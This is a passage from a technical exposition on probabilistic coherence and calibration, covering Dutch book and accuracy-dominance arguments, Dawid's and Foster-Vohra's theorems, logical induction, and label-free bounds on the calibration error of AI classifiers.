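The philosopher Brian Hedden identifies a more basic problem, which is that calculating a fair price already assumes the complement rule. To call 0.6 a fair price for a bet on A, we multiply the gain of 0.4 by 0.6 and the loss of 0.6 by 1 − 0.6. The second weight is supposed to be the agent's credence in not-A, but an agent could have a credence of 0.6 in both A and not-A. If it uses those credences as the weights, its expected profit at a price x is 0.6(1 − x) − 0.6x, which is 0 when x = 0.5. The same holds for a bet on not-A. The agent's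 prices are therefore coherent, and nobody can make a Dutch book against it, even though its credences are incoherent.

Coherence also requires certainty about every logical truth. Anyone less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem is open to a sure loss, because the theorem is true in every possible case, but doubt may be reasonable for someone who has not heard that it has been proved. In a test built on hard mathematics, ignorance would therefore count as incoherence. This matters less for Andrews's tests, which use events whose logical relations the tester knows by construction, such as combinations of rain and sunshine.

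A common reply to several of these objections is that the Dutch book matters because it reveals a fault in the agent's evaluations, not because the agent would lose money. The agent considers each bet fair, although together the bets guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts a version of this reply, provided that credences and evaluations of bets are linked in the way the argument assumes. An evaluator of AI systems doesn't need that assumption, because L(p) measures how far reports are from coherence whether or not the system bets. However, L(p) gives no reason to think that the reports are inaccurate.

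### Accuracy dominance

That gap led Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, to replace money with accuracy. A sure loss of money is a practical reason to change one's credences, but Joyce wanted one based on how well they represent the world. He set out conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet. He then proved that, under every such measure, for any incoherent set of credences some coherent set dominates it, meaning that the coherent set is more accurate in every possible case.

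Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a two-way result. Take any continuous proper scoring rule, apply it to each report and add up the penalties. Then:

1. Every incoherent set of reports has a coherent alternative with a strictly lower total penalty in every possible case.
2. No coherent set of reports has an alternative that does at least as well in every possible case.

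For squared error, the first part follows from the same geometry as the Dutch book. Moving from p to the closest coherent point p* reduces the squared distance to every possible list of truth values by at least the squared distance moved. For example, the pair (0.6, 0.6) has a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether A is true or false, while (0.5, 0.5) has a penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The difference of 0.02 equals the bettor's profit with stakes of −0.1. For other proper scoring rules, the proof replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a more general measure of separation.

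The second part follows from the definition of a proper scoring rule. A coherent set of reports has the lowest expected penalty under the measure it came from. If an alternative did at least as well in every case, its expected penalty would be at least as low, which is impossible.

Predd and colleagues also give an example with two events, E and F, where E implies F. We can read E as Argentina winning the World Cup and F as Argentina surviving the group stage. Reports of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F violate monotonicity, and reports of 0.6 and 0.9 receive lower penalties in all three possible cases. The penalties are 0.17 instead of 0.205 if Argentina wins the cup, 0.37 instead of 1.105 if it only survives the group stage, and 1.17 instead of 1.205 if it does neither.

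### A coherent report can score far worse

The theorem promises that some coherent alternative is better. Most coherent alternatives come with no such promise.

| Reports for A and not A | Coherent? | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | no | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | yes | 0.0002 | 1.9602 |

When A is false, the coherent pair (0.99, 0.01) has a penalty of about 1.96, nearly four times that of the incoherent pair (0.6, 0.6). The only coherent pairs that beat (0.6, 0.6) whether A is true or false give A a probability between about 0.49 and 0.51. A model that gave (0.99, 0.01) for every claim in a large set would have a lower average penalty than one that gave (0.6, 0.6) only if more than about 73% of the claims were true. Accuracy dominance compares an incoherent set of reports only with the coherent sets that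 beat it in every case, so it cannot show which of two models is more accurate.

Accuracy in this sense is also different from calibration. Forecaster Z's two daily reports, for example, were each calibrated but never summed to 1. Averaging its two repairs gave the closest coherent reports, so the theorem guaranteed a better Brier score, but the calibration error rose. A developer can therefore use consistency alone, without labels, to lower a model's squared error on a set of related questions and still make its calibration worse.

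### Objections to the accuracy argument

The dominance result depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we use absolute error instead of squared error, a system that reports x for A and y for not-A gets a penalty of 1 − x + y if A is true and 1 + x − y if A is false. These penalties always add up to 2, so no pair of reports can have a lower penalty than another in both cases, and incoherent pairs are not dominated. The usual reply is that absolute error is a bad measure because it rewards exaggeration. Predd and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but 0.47 for reporting 0.65. The result depends less on how the individual scores are combined. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) proves dominance under much weaker conditions than the requirement that the total penalty be a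 sum of separate scores for each report.

Different proper scoring rules can lead to different repairs. Under squared error, the repair for (0.6, 0.2) is (0.7, 0.3), which scores better whether A is true or false. If the penalty is instead minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the repair is about (0.710, 0.290). That pair does not dominate the original under squared error, because its penalty when A is false is 1.008 and the original's is 1.00. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes the objection that an agent might reasonably keep its original probabilities if different legitimate measures favor different replacements. One response is to argue for a single measure, and the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions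 that single out the Brier score. A developer can also avoid the problem by choosing a scoring rule in advance.

The comparison must also use a fixed list of questions. The pair (0.5, 0.5) has a total penalty of 0.50, but a system that reported 0.5 for A and said nothing about not-A would have a penalty of only 0.25. Averaging the penalties instead of adding them removes this advantage, but a system can still get a perfect score by answering only questions about tautologies.

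Dominance reasoning also fails when a report affects the event. Suppose someone makes A true if you report 0.8 for A and 0.1 for not-A, and otherwise chooses the outcome that makes your reports inaccurate. The coherent alternatives to (0.8, 0.1) would be more accurate if the outcome stayed the same, but switching to one of them changes the outcome. Joyce and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew accept that the argument applies only where reports don't influence the event.

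Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that replacing incoherent reports with ones that dominate them may mean ignoring the evidence. Suppose you know that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and you report 0.7 for heads and 0.6 for tails. Under squared error, every pair that dominates yours gives heads a probability other than 0.7, even though 0.7 is the number your evidence supports. The closest coherent pair is (0.55, 0.45).

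The obvious correction is (0.7, 0.3), but it does not dominate the original reports, because its penalty is higher if the coin lands tails (0.98 against 0.65). Its expected penalty under the known chance is lower, at 0.42, compared with 0.465 for (0.55, 0.45) and 0.51 for the original reports. Pettigrew and others have proved a more general result that compares expected penalties under every chance function the evidence allows, instead of penalties in every possible case. If each of those chance functions assigns probability 1 to being the true one, this comparison supports both the axioms and Lewis's Principal Principle, so it favors (0.7, 0.3). But the comparison requires information about chances as well as the system's answers, and it assumes that a rational agent should defer to those chances.

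## When a coherent forecaster becomes calibrated over time

A forecaster who sees each day's weather before giving the next forecast can learn from its errors. Coherence then applies across days as well as within each day. Each forecast must be the conditional probability of rain given the weather so far, under a single probability measure, Π, over all possible sequences of wet and dry days. Statisticians call Π the prior and a forecaster who works this way Bayesian. Learning strengthens the link between coherence and calibration, but every theorem that connects the two requires an assumption beyond coherence.

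### Dawid's theorem

The statistician Philip Dawid proved the best-known of these results in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). He compares forecasts with outcomes on a set of days chosen by a rule, which may use anything known by the day before, including the forecast itself. The rule can pick every day with a forecast chance of rain between 0.69 and 0.71, or every day that follows a wet one. It can't use the day's own weather, because a rule that picked only dry days would make almost any forecaster look miscalibrated.

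Let yₙ be 1 if the nth chosen day is wet and 0 if it is dry, and let pₙ be the forecast for that day. Dawid's theorem is that the following has probability 1 under Π: if the rule goes on choosing days forever, then

(y₁ + … + yₙ)/n − (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n → 0.

A coherent forecaster is therefore certain that, in the long run, rain will fall on about 70% of the days for which it gives a 0.7 probability of rain.

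The proof follows the daily errors, dₙ = yₙ − pₙ. Since pₙ is the conditional probability of rain under Π, the expected error given the past is 0 every day. Now divide each error by n and keep a running total:

Uₙ = d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3 + … + dₙ/n.

This total is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. The expected square of any one error is at most 1/4, and the products of errors from different days have expected value 0. So the expected square of Uₙ never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. A martingale whose expected square stays bounded converges to a finite limit with probability 1. By Kronecker's lemma, whenever the sum of dₙ/n converges, the average (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n tends to 0, which proves the theorem.

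Every "expected" and every "probability 1" in this argument refers to Π, the forecaster's own measure. Suppose two coherent forecasters work in a town where each day has an independent 0.3 chance of rain. One, the dogmatist, is certain that each day has an independent 0.8 chance of rain. Under that measure, past weather is no evidence about future weather, so the dogmatist reports 0.8 forever, like forecaster Y, and stays wrong by 0.5. Dawid's theorem still applies to the dogmatist, who gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency of 0.8 and probability 0 to the 0.3 that actually occurs.

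The learner also believes that the days are independent and share one chance of rain. The learner starts with a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all values of that chance from 0 to 1. After r wet days out of n, the learner's forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). After 300 wet days out of 1,000, it is 301/1,002, or about 0.300.

The theorem also requires the forecaster to learn the outcomes. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the case without feedback for exchangeable events, meaning events whose order makes no difference to the forecaster. In that case, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only if it regards the events as independent. Suppose the learner had to give all 1,000 forecasts in advance. It would report 0.5 for every day, but its prior makes every number of wet days from 0 to 1,000 equally likely, so it could not be confident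 that about half the days would be wet. A language model that answers a thousand questions in a batch, without learning any of the answers, is in the same position if it assigns some probability to its errors being related.

### What the prior has to leave open

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed that a coherent forecaster succeeds if Q, the measure that generates the weather, is absolutely continuous with respect to Π. This means that every event with probability 0 under Π also has probability 0 under Q, so the forecaster has not ruled out anything that could happen. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the Blackwell–Dubins theorem that, under this condition, the forecaster's conditional probabilities for the whole future approach those of Q, with Q-probability 1. Calibration follows more directly. By Dawid's theorem, the sequences on which the forecaster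 is miscalibrated have probability 0 under Π, so they also have probability 0 under Q.

The dogmatist fails this condition by ruling out a long-run frequency of 0.3. The learner fails it too, because a uniform prior gives probability 0 to any exact value, including 0.3, and under Q the long-run frequency is certain to be 0.3. QuantEcon's lecture makes the same point about a coin with a fixed 0.65 chance of heads. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem would cover the learner if the town's chance of rain had been drawn at random from a smooth distribution.

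For a fixed chance, a weaker condition separates the two forecasters. The philosopher Gordon Belot, citing the statistician David Freedman, explains in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) that with finitely many possible outcomes per trial, a Bayesian's beliefs converge to the true chance exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, however small. If the true chance is 0.3, the uniform prior meets this condition, but the dogmatist's prior fails it because it puts all its weight on 0.8. With infinitely many possible outcomes, the condition is no longer sufficient. Freedman constructed priors that meet it and still lead the agent to near certainty in a false hypothesis.

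Two forecasters can agree about the next observation long before they agree about the whole future. In QuantEcon's simulation, two Bayesians start with probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89 for heads and watch the same coin. After 600 tosses, 64.3% of them heads, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.011, but they still differ by 0.23 on some event about the infinite future. *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies a weaker kind of merging that concerns only the near future and doesn't require absolute continuity.

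The learner can be calibrated even when its model of the weather is wrong. Dawid notes that its forecasts converge whenever the frequency of rain does, so they pass the usual calibration test even if wet days tend to follow wet days. Suppose it rains on 30% of all days but on 60% of the days after rain. The learner treats days as independent, so it still forecasts about 0.3 every day. Only a test restricted to the days after rain would reveal that the forecasts for those days are too low by 0.3.

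### The certainty that coherence requires

Dawid thought his theorem was a problem for coherence. Coherence forces a forecaster to give probability 0 to its own long-run miscalibration, which violates Cromwell's rule that nothing that could really happen should be given probability 0. Real forecasters are seldom perfectly calibrated, and no sensible one would be certain that it was.

A coherent forecaster also can't calculate a probability and then adjust it to fit its past record. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days when it forecast a 0.3 chance of rain. If it reported 0.2 the next time it calculated 0.3, it would be giving two probabilities to one event on the same evidence, because the calculation already took its record into account. Dawid advised treating a prior like any other statistical model and replacing it when it stops working. He admitted that this is incoherent and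 doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. He argued that nobody can fully specify Π, because that would require foreseeing every discovery that might ever bear on the weather and deciding in advance how to respond to each. Someone who had done so would already have taken any run of bad forecasts into account, and would have no reason to revise Π when one came. Kadane also pointed out that no finite run of errors contradicts a claim about a limit. His reply defends coherence as an ideal, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a real forecaster's prior is any good.

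Belot extends the complaint in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). An agent sees a sequence of ones and zeros, one at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. Suppose the agent is open-minded, meaning that no finite amount of data settles its opinion for good. We can then keep it from ever reaching a final answer by showing it part of a periodic sequence until its credence in periodicity is above one half, switching to a continuation that isn't periodic until its credence falls below one half, and repeating this forever. Belot objects that a coherent agent must give such failures probability 0 while knowing exactly how to construct them. He does not blame coherence for the failures themselves, because every method of guessing, Bayesian or not, faces them. Adjusting the prior to handle those sequences only produces failures on others.

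Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, proves that every forecasting system fails a very undemanding calibration test on "typical" sequences. The test only requires the average error to approach zero on days with forecasts of at least 0.5 and also on days with forecasts below 0.5. "Typical" is a topological term that can be explained with a game in which two players take turns adding a stretch of weather to the record. A property is typical if the second player can guarantee that the infinite record has it. To make the forecaster fail, the second player adds a wet day whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and a dry day otherwise, until the average error in one of the two groups is at least 0.25. The first player can't prevent this on any turn, so the average error in at least one group reaches 0.25 or more infinitely often.

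A sequence can be "typical" in this sense without being likely. In the same game, the second player can push the overall frequency of rain above 0.9, then below 0.1, and so on forever, so a typical sequence has no long-run frequency of rain. Nobody expects weather or coins to behave this way. Belot's theorem shows that there are a great many sequences on which a forecaster fails to become calibrated, but it gives us no reason to expect one of them.

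Another reply disputes that coherence requires so much confidence. The philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Bayesian Humility* that Belot's argument depends on countable additivity, the infinite version of the third axiom. Bayesians who don't think rationality requires countable additivity can doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. (Dawid also assumed countable additivity, but he believed that his general conclusion would hold without it.) *Deceptive Credences* (2020), a later paper in the dispute, describes ways that convergence can fail. In the extreme case, the agent's probabilities approach certainty in a false hypothesis, and the agent can't distinguish this from becoming certain of a true one.

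Belot himself considers two more replies. One is to dismiss the failures as sceptical fantasies, like being deceived by a demon. He answers that in his example the data eventually rule out every false sequence, whereas data do not eventually rule out a deceiving demon. The other is to forbid open-minded priors. Belot finds this strange for a physical system that may be chaotic, because some finite record would then have to settle forever whether the system is periodic. In any case, the calibration result applies to every prior, open-minded or not.

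Whichever side is right, an evaluator should ignore the probability that a coherent system assigns to its own future calibration, because a dogmatic system assigns the same probability as one that learns from evidence.

### Calibration as a possibility

In 1983 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used calibration to argue for coherence. He required only that a set of reports could match the frequencies. If a forecaster reports 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, the frequencies on all the days with those reports can't match both, because they must sum to 1. Reports of 0.8 and 0.2 would match if, for example, the forecaster gave them on five days and it rained on four. Frequencies obey the probability axioms, so only coherent reports can match them. Every coherent set of reports matches the frequencies in some possible run of cases, either exactly or as closely as we like.

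This argument links coherence to frequencies, which the betting argument does not, but the link is weak. The dogmatist's 0.8 could have been calibrated in a wetter town, though it wasn't in this one. The argument also depends on checking all the answers together, since forecaster Z was calibrated on each question separately without being coherent.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that calibration is a poor foundation for anything. Every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is sure of being calibrated in the long run, so expecting to be calibrated is no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. In the short run, a forecaster can sometimes lower its expected calibration error by misreporting its credences. Suppose its credence in rain is 0.9 for Saturday and 0.1 for Sunday, and it treats the two days as independent. If it reports those numbers, its expected calibration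 error over the weekend is 0.18. If it reports 0.5 for both days, the error is 0 when exactly one day is wet, which has probability 0.82, and 0.5 otherwise, so the expected error is 0.09. Hedging therefore halves the expected calibration error, but the expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25.

### Calibration against an adversary

Dawid had left open whether some coherent prior might take its own record into account so well that it could never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled this in a one-page paper. Suppose that whenever the forecaster reports x, the chance of rain that day is

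f(x) = x + 1/2 if x ≤ 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x if x > 1/2.

A report of 0.3 makes the chance of rain 0.8, and a report of 0.8 makes it 0.2. No forecast x equals f(x), the chance of rain it produces, so on the days with any given forecast, the frequency of rain approaches a different number. Every deterministic forecaster, coherent or not, therefore fails to become calibrated. Belot also describes a simpler adversary that makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, so the forecast is wrong by at least 0.5 every day.

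Although these constructions define the weather in terms of the forecast, the weather need not respond to it. A deterministic forecaster's reports depend only on past weather, so we can work out the bad sequence in advance. The learner's first forecast is 1/2, so the simpler adversary makes the first day dry. The next forecast is 1/3, so the second day is wet. That brings the forecast back to 1/2, so the third day is dry, and the weather keeps alternating. It is always dry when the learner reports 1/2 and always wet when it reports anything lower (1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on). The pattern is simple, but the learner can't predict it because its prior gives probability 0 to endless perfect alternation.

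Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can get its probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, for any sequence of outcomes, by choosing its reports partly at random. This holds even if an adversary picks each outcome knowing the forecaster's method and the full history, as long as the adversary doesn't know the result of the current random draw.

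Hart (2022) gives a short proof in *Calibrated Forecasts*. It treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it could report each day's actual probability of rain and be calibrated, so it has a good reply to every strategy. The minimax theorem lets us reverse the order of the choices when both players may randomise, so some single strategy of the forecaster must do well against every rainmaker. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, on average over the forecaster's random choices. An error of 0.1 therefore takes at most 1,000 days, and an error of 0.01 at most a million.

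We can also see how such a method works from day to day. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, and keeps a balance for each: the number of wet days among those given that value, minus the number the forecasts implied. Suppose it has reported 0.4 on ten days, six of them wet, and 0.5 on ten days, four of them wet. The balances are 6 − 4 = 2 and 4 − 5 = −1. Using 0.4 today would increase its imbalance if it rains, and using 0.5 would increase its imbalance if it stays dry. So the forecaster chooses 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3, giving less weight to the value with the larger imbalance. The sum of the squared balances is now 2² + 1² = 5, and its expected value after today is about 5.4 whether it rains or not. (If the forecaster always used 0.4, rain would raise it to 7.76.)

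A suitable choice always exists because the balance for 0 can't be negative and the balance for 1 can't be positive. Either some value has a balance of exactly 0, or two neighbouring values have balances of opposite signs, as here. A finer grid makes the long-run error as small as we like. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, report that with randomised methods, the amount by which the error exceeds a fixed tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T forecasts. They prove that this rate can't be improved in general.

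This procedure uses no facts about weather, so it would work equally well for elections or for the truth of a language model's answers, provided that the outcomes kept coming in. A forecaster can pass the usual calibration test knowing only its past forecasts and their outcomes. Foster and Hart (2023) conclude that this casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise. In their example, it again rains every other day, and a forecaster who reports 50% every day is as well calibrated as one who reports 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days.

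Harder tests of calibration are more informative. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes Dawid's 1985 theorem that two forecasters must eventually give nearly the same forecasts if both are calibrated on every test set that a computer program could pick out. If one kept reporting at least 0.1 more than the other, we could select just those days, and the frequency of rain on them could not match both forecasts. The forecaster who always reports 50% would fail on the odd-numbered days. However, Belot notes that on some sequences no computable forecaster passes all of these tests. A real evaluation can check only a few test sets, and if these are known beforehand, the designer of a randomised method can make it calibrated on them.

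### Logical induction

Oakes's adversary changes the weather completely when the forecast moves from just below 0.5 to just above it. By contrast, *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* considers a sceptic who announces each day how much to bet at every possible forecast, which sets the price of the bet. If the stake is a continuous function of the forecast, the forecaster can always prevent the sceptic from making money, without randomising. If the stake is 0 at some forecast, the forecaster reports that forecast. If the sceptic would buy at every price, the forecaster reports 1, because a bet that costs 1 can't pay more than 1. If the sceptic would sell at every price, the forecaster reports 0.

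In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues applied a related idea to uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary coherence would require a reasoner to be certain of every theorem from the start. They instead imagine a market where shares in mathematical sentences work like de Finetti's bets and the reasoner's probabilities are the prices. Each day a theorem prover, which they call a deductive process, adds to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner sets new prices.

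A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that "efficiently" means the trader's strategy runs in polynomial time, so its running time does not grow too quickly from day to day. A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount, so a trader that can make only a few safe profits does not count. Winnings and losses are "possible" if they occur under some assignment of truth values that doesn't contradict the sentences proved so far.

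This criterion tests a reasoner against traders of limited ability, who need time to find mistakes, instead of the all-knowing bookmaker of the one-shot Dutch book. A reasoner that meets it can therefore be incoherent on any particular day. But its prices must become coherent in the limit, because if the prices of a sentence and its negation summed to 1.2 forever, a trader could keep selling both at a profit.

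Calibration comes from the same kind of argument. Suppose a program can quickly generate an endless list of sentences, one per day, each of which the theorem prover will eventually prove or refute, and the reasoner keeps pricing them near 0.8 on the day they appear, although only 30% are true. A trader could sell a share of each sentence, collecting about 0.8 and paying out 0.3 on average. By limiting how many bets were open at once, it could cap its possible losses while its winnings grew without limit. The criterion therefore rules out the dogmatist's permanent error of 0.5 on such a list.

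The theorem is weaker than full calibration. If the price lies between two numbers a and b on infinitely many days, the running proportion of true sentences on those days must keep returning to values arbitrarily close to the range from a to b, but it need not stay there. If proofs arrive very late, the prices can drift for a long time before any trader profits from the error. Another theorem guarantees that the average error goes to 0 when the answers arrive soon enough after the forecasts.

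The guarantee holds only in the limit, so a market could have nonsense prices for its first million days and still meet the criterion. It also covers only lists of questions that an efficient program can generate, not arbitrary collections of hard questions. *Logical Induction* includes an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing number of possible traders into one "supertrader" and looks for prices at which the supertrader can't profit. The algorithm is computable but far too slow for practical use.

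### What each result adds to coherence

Dawid's theorem shows only that a coherent forecaster is confident it will be calibrated. Concluding that it will actually be calibrated requires the further assumption that its prior has not ruled out what actually happens. Foster and Vohra's method needs neither a prior nor this assumption, because it randomises its forecasts and uses the record of past outcomes, but those forecasts may contain little information. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader in a large class can exploit the forecaster over unlimited time. One consequence is that the forecasts become coherent in the limit.

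All three theorems require a continuing supply of outcomes, whereas consistency checks were meant to work without them. A language model with fixed weights that answers unrelated questions and receives no feedback on whether it was right does not meet the conditions of any of these theorems, however coherent its answers are.

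## What inconsistent answers reveal about calibration when no labels exist

Suppose a support desk asks a model two separate questions about every ticket: whether it requests a refund, and whether it requests something else instead. Over a month, the probabilities average 0.6 for a refund and 0.5 for something else. If both sets of answers were calibrated, 60% of the tickets would be refund requests and 50% would not. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least one set must be miscalibrated, and we can tell this without reading any tickets.

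Kato works out the limits of this argument. The preprint dates from October 2026, so its proofs have had little outside scrutiny, though most use standard tools and the main example is small enough to check by hand.

### Three ways to group the answers

A bundle is the set of answers to all the related questions about one ticket. Kato calls the set of all coherent bundles the coherent polytope. For a question and its negation, the polytope is the line segment of pairs that sum to 1. It is a triangle for three labels of which exactly one applies.

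Kato defines the calibration error of a set of bundles as a weighted average of the errors on the separate questions. The error on each question depends on which tickets we group together before comparing answers with frequencies:

- **On average:** we put all the tickets in one group and compare the average answer with the overall frequency.
- **Per value:** we group tickets that received the same answer to that question. This is the ordinary calibration error.
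- **Per bundle:** we group tickets only if they received the same answers to all the questions.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group, so splitting a group can raise the total error but not lower it. As with the rain forecaster Z, answers calibrated per value are coherent on average but need not be on any given day. Incoherent averages therefore rule out calibration per value. The test also works for inequalities. If every refund request is a billing request, but the answers average 0.8 for "refund" and 0.2 for "billing", the calibration error is at least 0.3 when the two questions are weighted equally.

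Kato's main example has four kinds of ticket, each making up a quarter of the total.

| Refund | Not refund | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Both columns average 0.5. If half the tickets are refund requests, both averages are right, so the provable error on average is 0.

When calibration is measured per bundle, each row's two probabilities have to match that row's own frequencies, which sum to 1. The row's two errors must therefore add up to at least the difference between the row's sum and 1. These differences are 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the average error is at least 0.375 per row, or 3/16 for each of the row's two questions.

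When calibration is measured separately for each reported value, the two rows with 0.50 for "not refund" belong to the same group, and 0.50 is correct if half of the tickets in that group are refund requests. Suppose a ticket is a refund request exactly when the model gives "refund" a probability of 1. Then all the "refund" answers are correct, and so is the 0.50 for "not refund". Only the 0.75 and 0.25 answers are wrong, each by 0.25 on a quarter of the tickets, so the error for "not refund" is 0.125 and the average over both questions is 1/16.

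We can therefore prove from the same answers a miscalibration of at least 0, 1/16 or 3/16, depending on how we define calibration. If an audit reported the average distance from the coherent polytope, 3/16, as the amount of miscalibration, its figure would be three times the 1/16 we can prove for ordinary calibration.

### A bettor who never sees the outcomes

We have found labels that leave a per-value error of 1/16, but other labels might leave less. To rule this out, Kato imagines a bettor who trades at the model's prices and never learns any outcomes. She counts only the profit she is sure of on each ticket. She can buy or sell at most one bet on each question, and her stake can depend only on the model's answer to that question.

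In the example, she buys the refund bet when it costs 0 and sells it when it costs 1. She buys the "not refund" bet at 0.75, sells it at 0.25 and ignores it at 0.50. When the prices are 0 and 0.75, she pays 0.75 for two bets, exactly one of which pays 1. When they are 1 and 0.25, she collects 1.25 and pays out 1. Either way she makes 0.25. She can't lose on the other tickets, but she may only break even. Her guaranteed profit averages 0.125 per ticket, or 1/16 per question.

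If the answers were calibrated per value, her bets would break even on average, because bets at each price would pay off as often as the price implied. When an answer differs from the frequency, each bet earns at most the difference on average. Her average profit therefore can't exceed the calibration error, whatever the labels are, and 1/16 is the smallest error possible.

Kato proves that the two numbers always match when there are finitely many possible bundles:

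smallest calibration error under any possible labels = largest average profit that the bettor can guarantee.

The two values match because they are the solutions of a linear program and its dual. The equality holds for all three kinds of calibration if we change what the bettor's stakes can depend on. Her stakes must be the same on every ticket for calibration on average, but can depend on all the answers for calibration per bundle. Andrews's Dutch book score limits the total stake, whereas Kato limits each stake separately so that the bettor's profit corresponds to a sum of errors on the separate questions.

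### Why zero means "not refuted"

If every bundle is coherent, the bettor can't guarantee a profit, and the provable error is 0 for all three kinds of calibration. The real error can still be large, as it was for the rain forecaster Y. A model that always answers (1, 0) when no ticket is a refund request has an error of 1, the maximum. Kato therefore interprets a provable error of 0 as "not refuted", never as "calibrated".

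Without labels, we can't refute a model's answers to a single question either, unless the event is certain or impossible. Whatever probabilities the model gives, the labels could have come from coin flips with those probabilities.

The bound also can't reflect a change in the labels. Kato simulated a predictor that gives a question and its negation the same answer, then varied how often the event happened while keeping the answers fixed. The true calibration error went from 0.31 to 0.25 to 0.45, while the bound stayed the same.

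A positive result depends on the auditor assuming the correct logical relations. In another simulation, the predictor was coherent and calibrated, but the auditor assumed that every item was either A or B, when some were C. The method then falsely reported an error of 0.2. Leaving out a doubtful relation is safer than including a wrong one, because an omission can only lower the bound.

### Which answer is wrong

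In the opening example, if 60% of the tickets were refund requests, the refund answers would be calibrated and all the error would be in the other answers. If 50% were refund requests, the other answers would be calibrated and all the error would be in the refund answers. Kato proves more generally that for any one question chosen in advance, provided its event is neither certain nor impossible, some possible labels make the answers to it calibrated, however inconsistent they are with the answers to the other questions.

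A lower bound of 0.05 on calibration error, whether on average or per value, implies that at least one question has an error of at least 0.05. To identify that question, an auditor needs labels or a reason to trust some of the answers.

### Why rounding can erase the evidence

Suppose half the tickets get the answers (0, 0.5) and half get (1, 0.5). The provable per-value error is 0, because the 0.5 is right if half of all the tickets are refund requests. If the model instead answers (0, 0.499) and (1, 0.501), each value occurs with only one kind of ticket, so grouping by value is the same as grouping by bundle. Both bundles' sums differ from 1 by 0.501, and the provable error rises to 0.2505. Rounding the answers to two decimals brings it back to 0.

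This would make the bound hard to use for monitoring a system over time. Kato's remedy is to limit how quickly the bettor can change her stakes. When an answer moves by some amount, her stake can move by at most H times that amount, where H is chosen in advance. With H = 2, the bound in this example changes gradually with the answers, but it is only about 0.0005, roughly 500 times smaller than the exact bound. Kato proves that every bound that changes continuously must sometimes be an arbitrarily small fraction of the exact one. With any positive H, the stable bound is still above 0 whenever the exact bound is, although a very small bound can take a great many items to detect.

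### A test on four predictors

Kato applied the stable bound to four predictors: TypeSafe's commercial model Jev, an open-weight decision model called Eikos-4B, the language model Eikos was built on (Qwen3.5-4B), and a text classifier based on DeBERTa. The predictors sorted news articles into four topics (the AG News data set) and encyclopedia entries into fourteen classes (DBpedia-14). For each news article, a predictor chose among the four topics and also judged, for each topic, whether the article was about it and whether it was about something else, which gave 12 probabilities. Each encyclopedia entry had 47, including some for added questions such as whether the entry was about an animal or a plant.

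Kato ran a pilot with 200 items from each data set, preregistered the settings and the planned bounds, and then collected the main data. The stakes for each item depended only on earlier items. The bounds allow for sampling error, so if the items are independent draws from one population, the probability that all the bounds hold is at least 95%. Kato also used the labels to estimate the actual per-value error, for comparison.

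| Predictor | News: provable error | News: estimate from labels | Encyclopedia: provable error | Encyclopedia: estimate from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | 0.059 | not collected | not collected |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.128 | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.215 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.121 | 0.032 | 0.050 |

All seven bounds became positive, each after between 170 and 1,580 items, and they were about half to nine-tenths as large as the estimates from labels. Within each data set, the bounds put the predictors in the same order as the estimates from labels, but this won't always happen, since a predictor with a low bound can have a high error.

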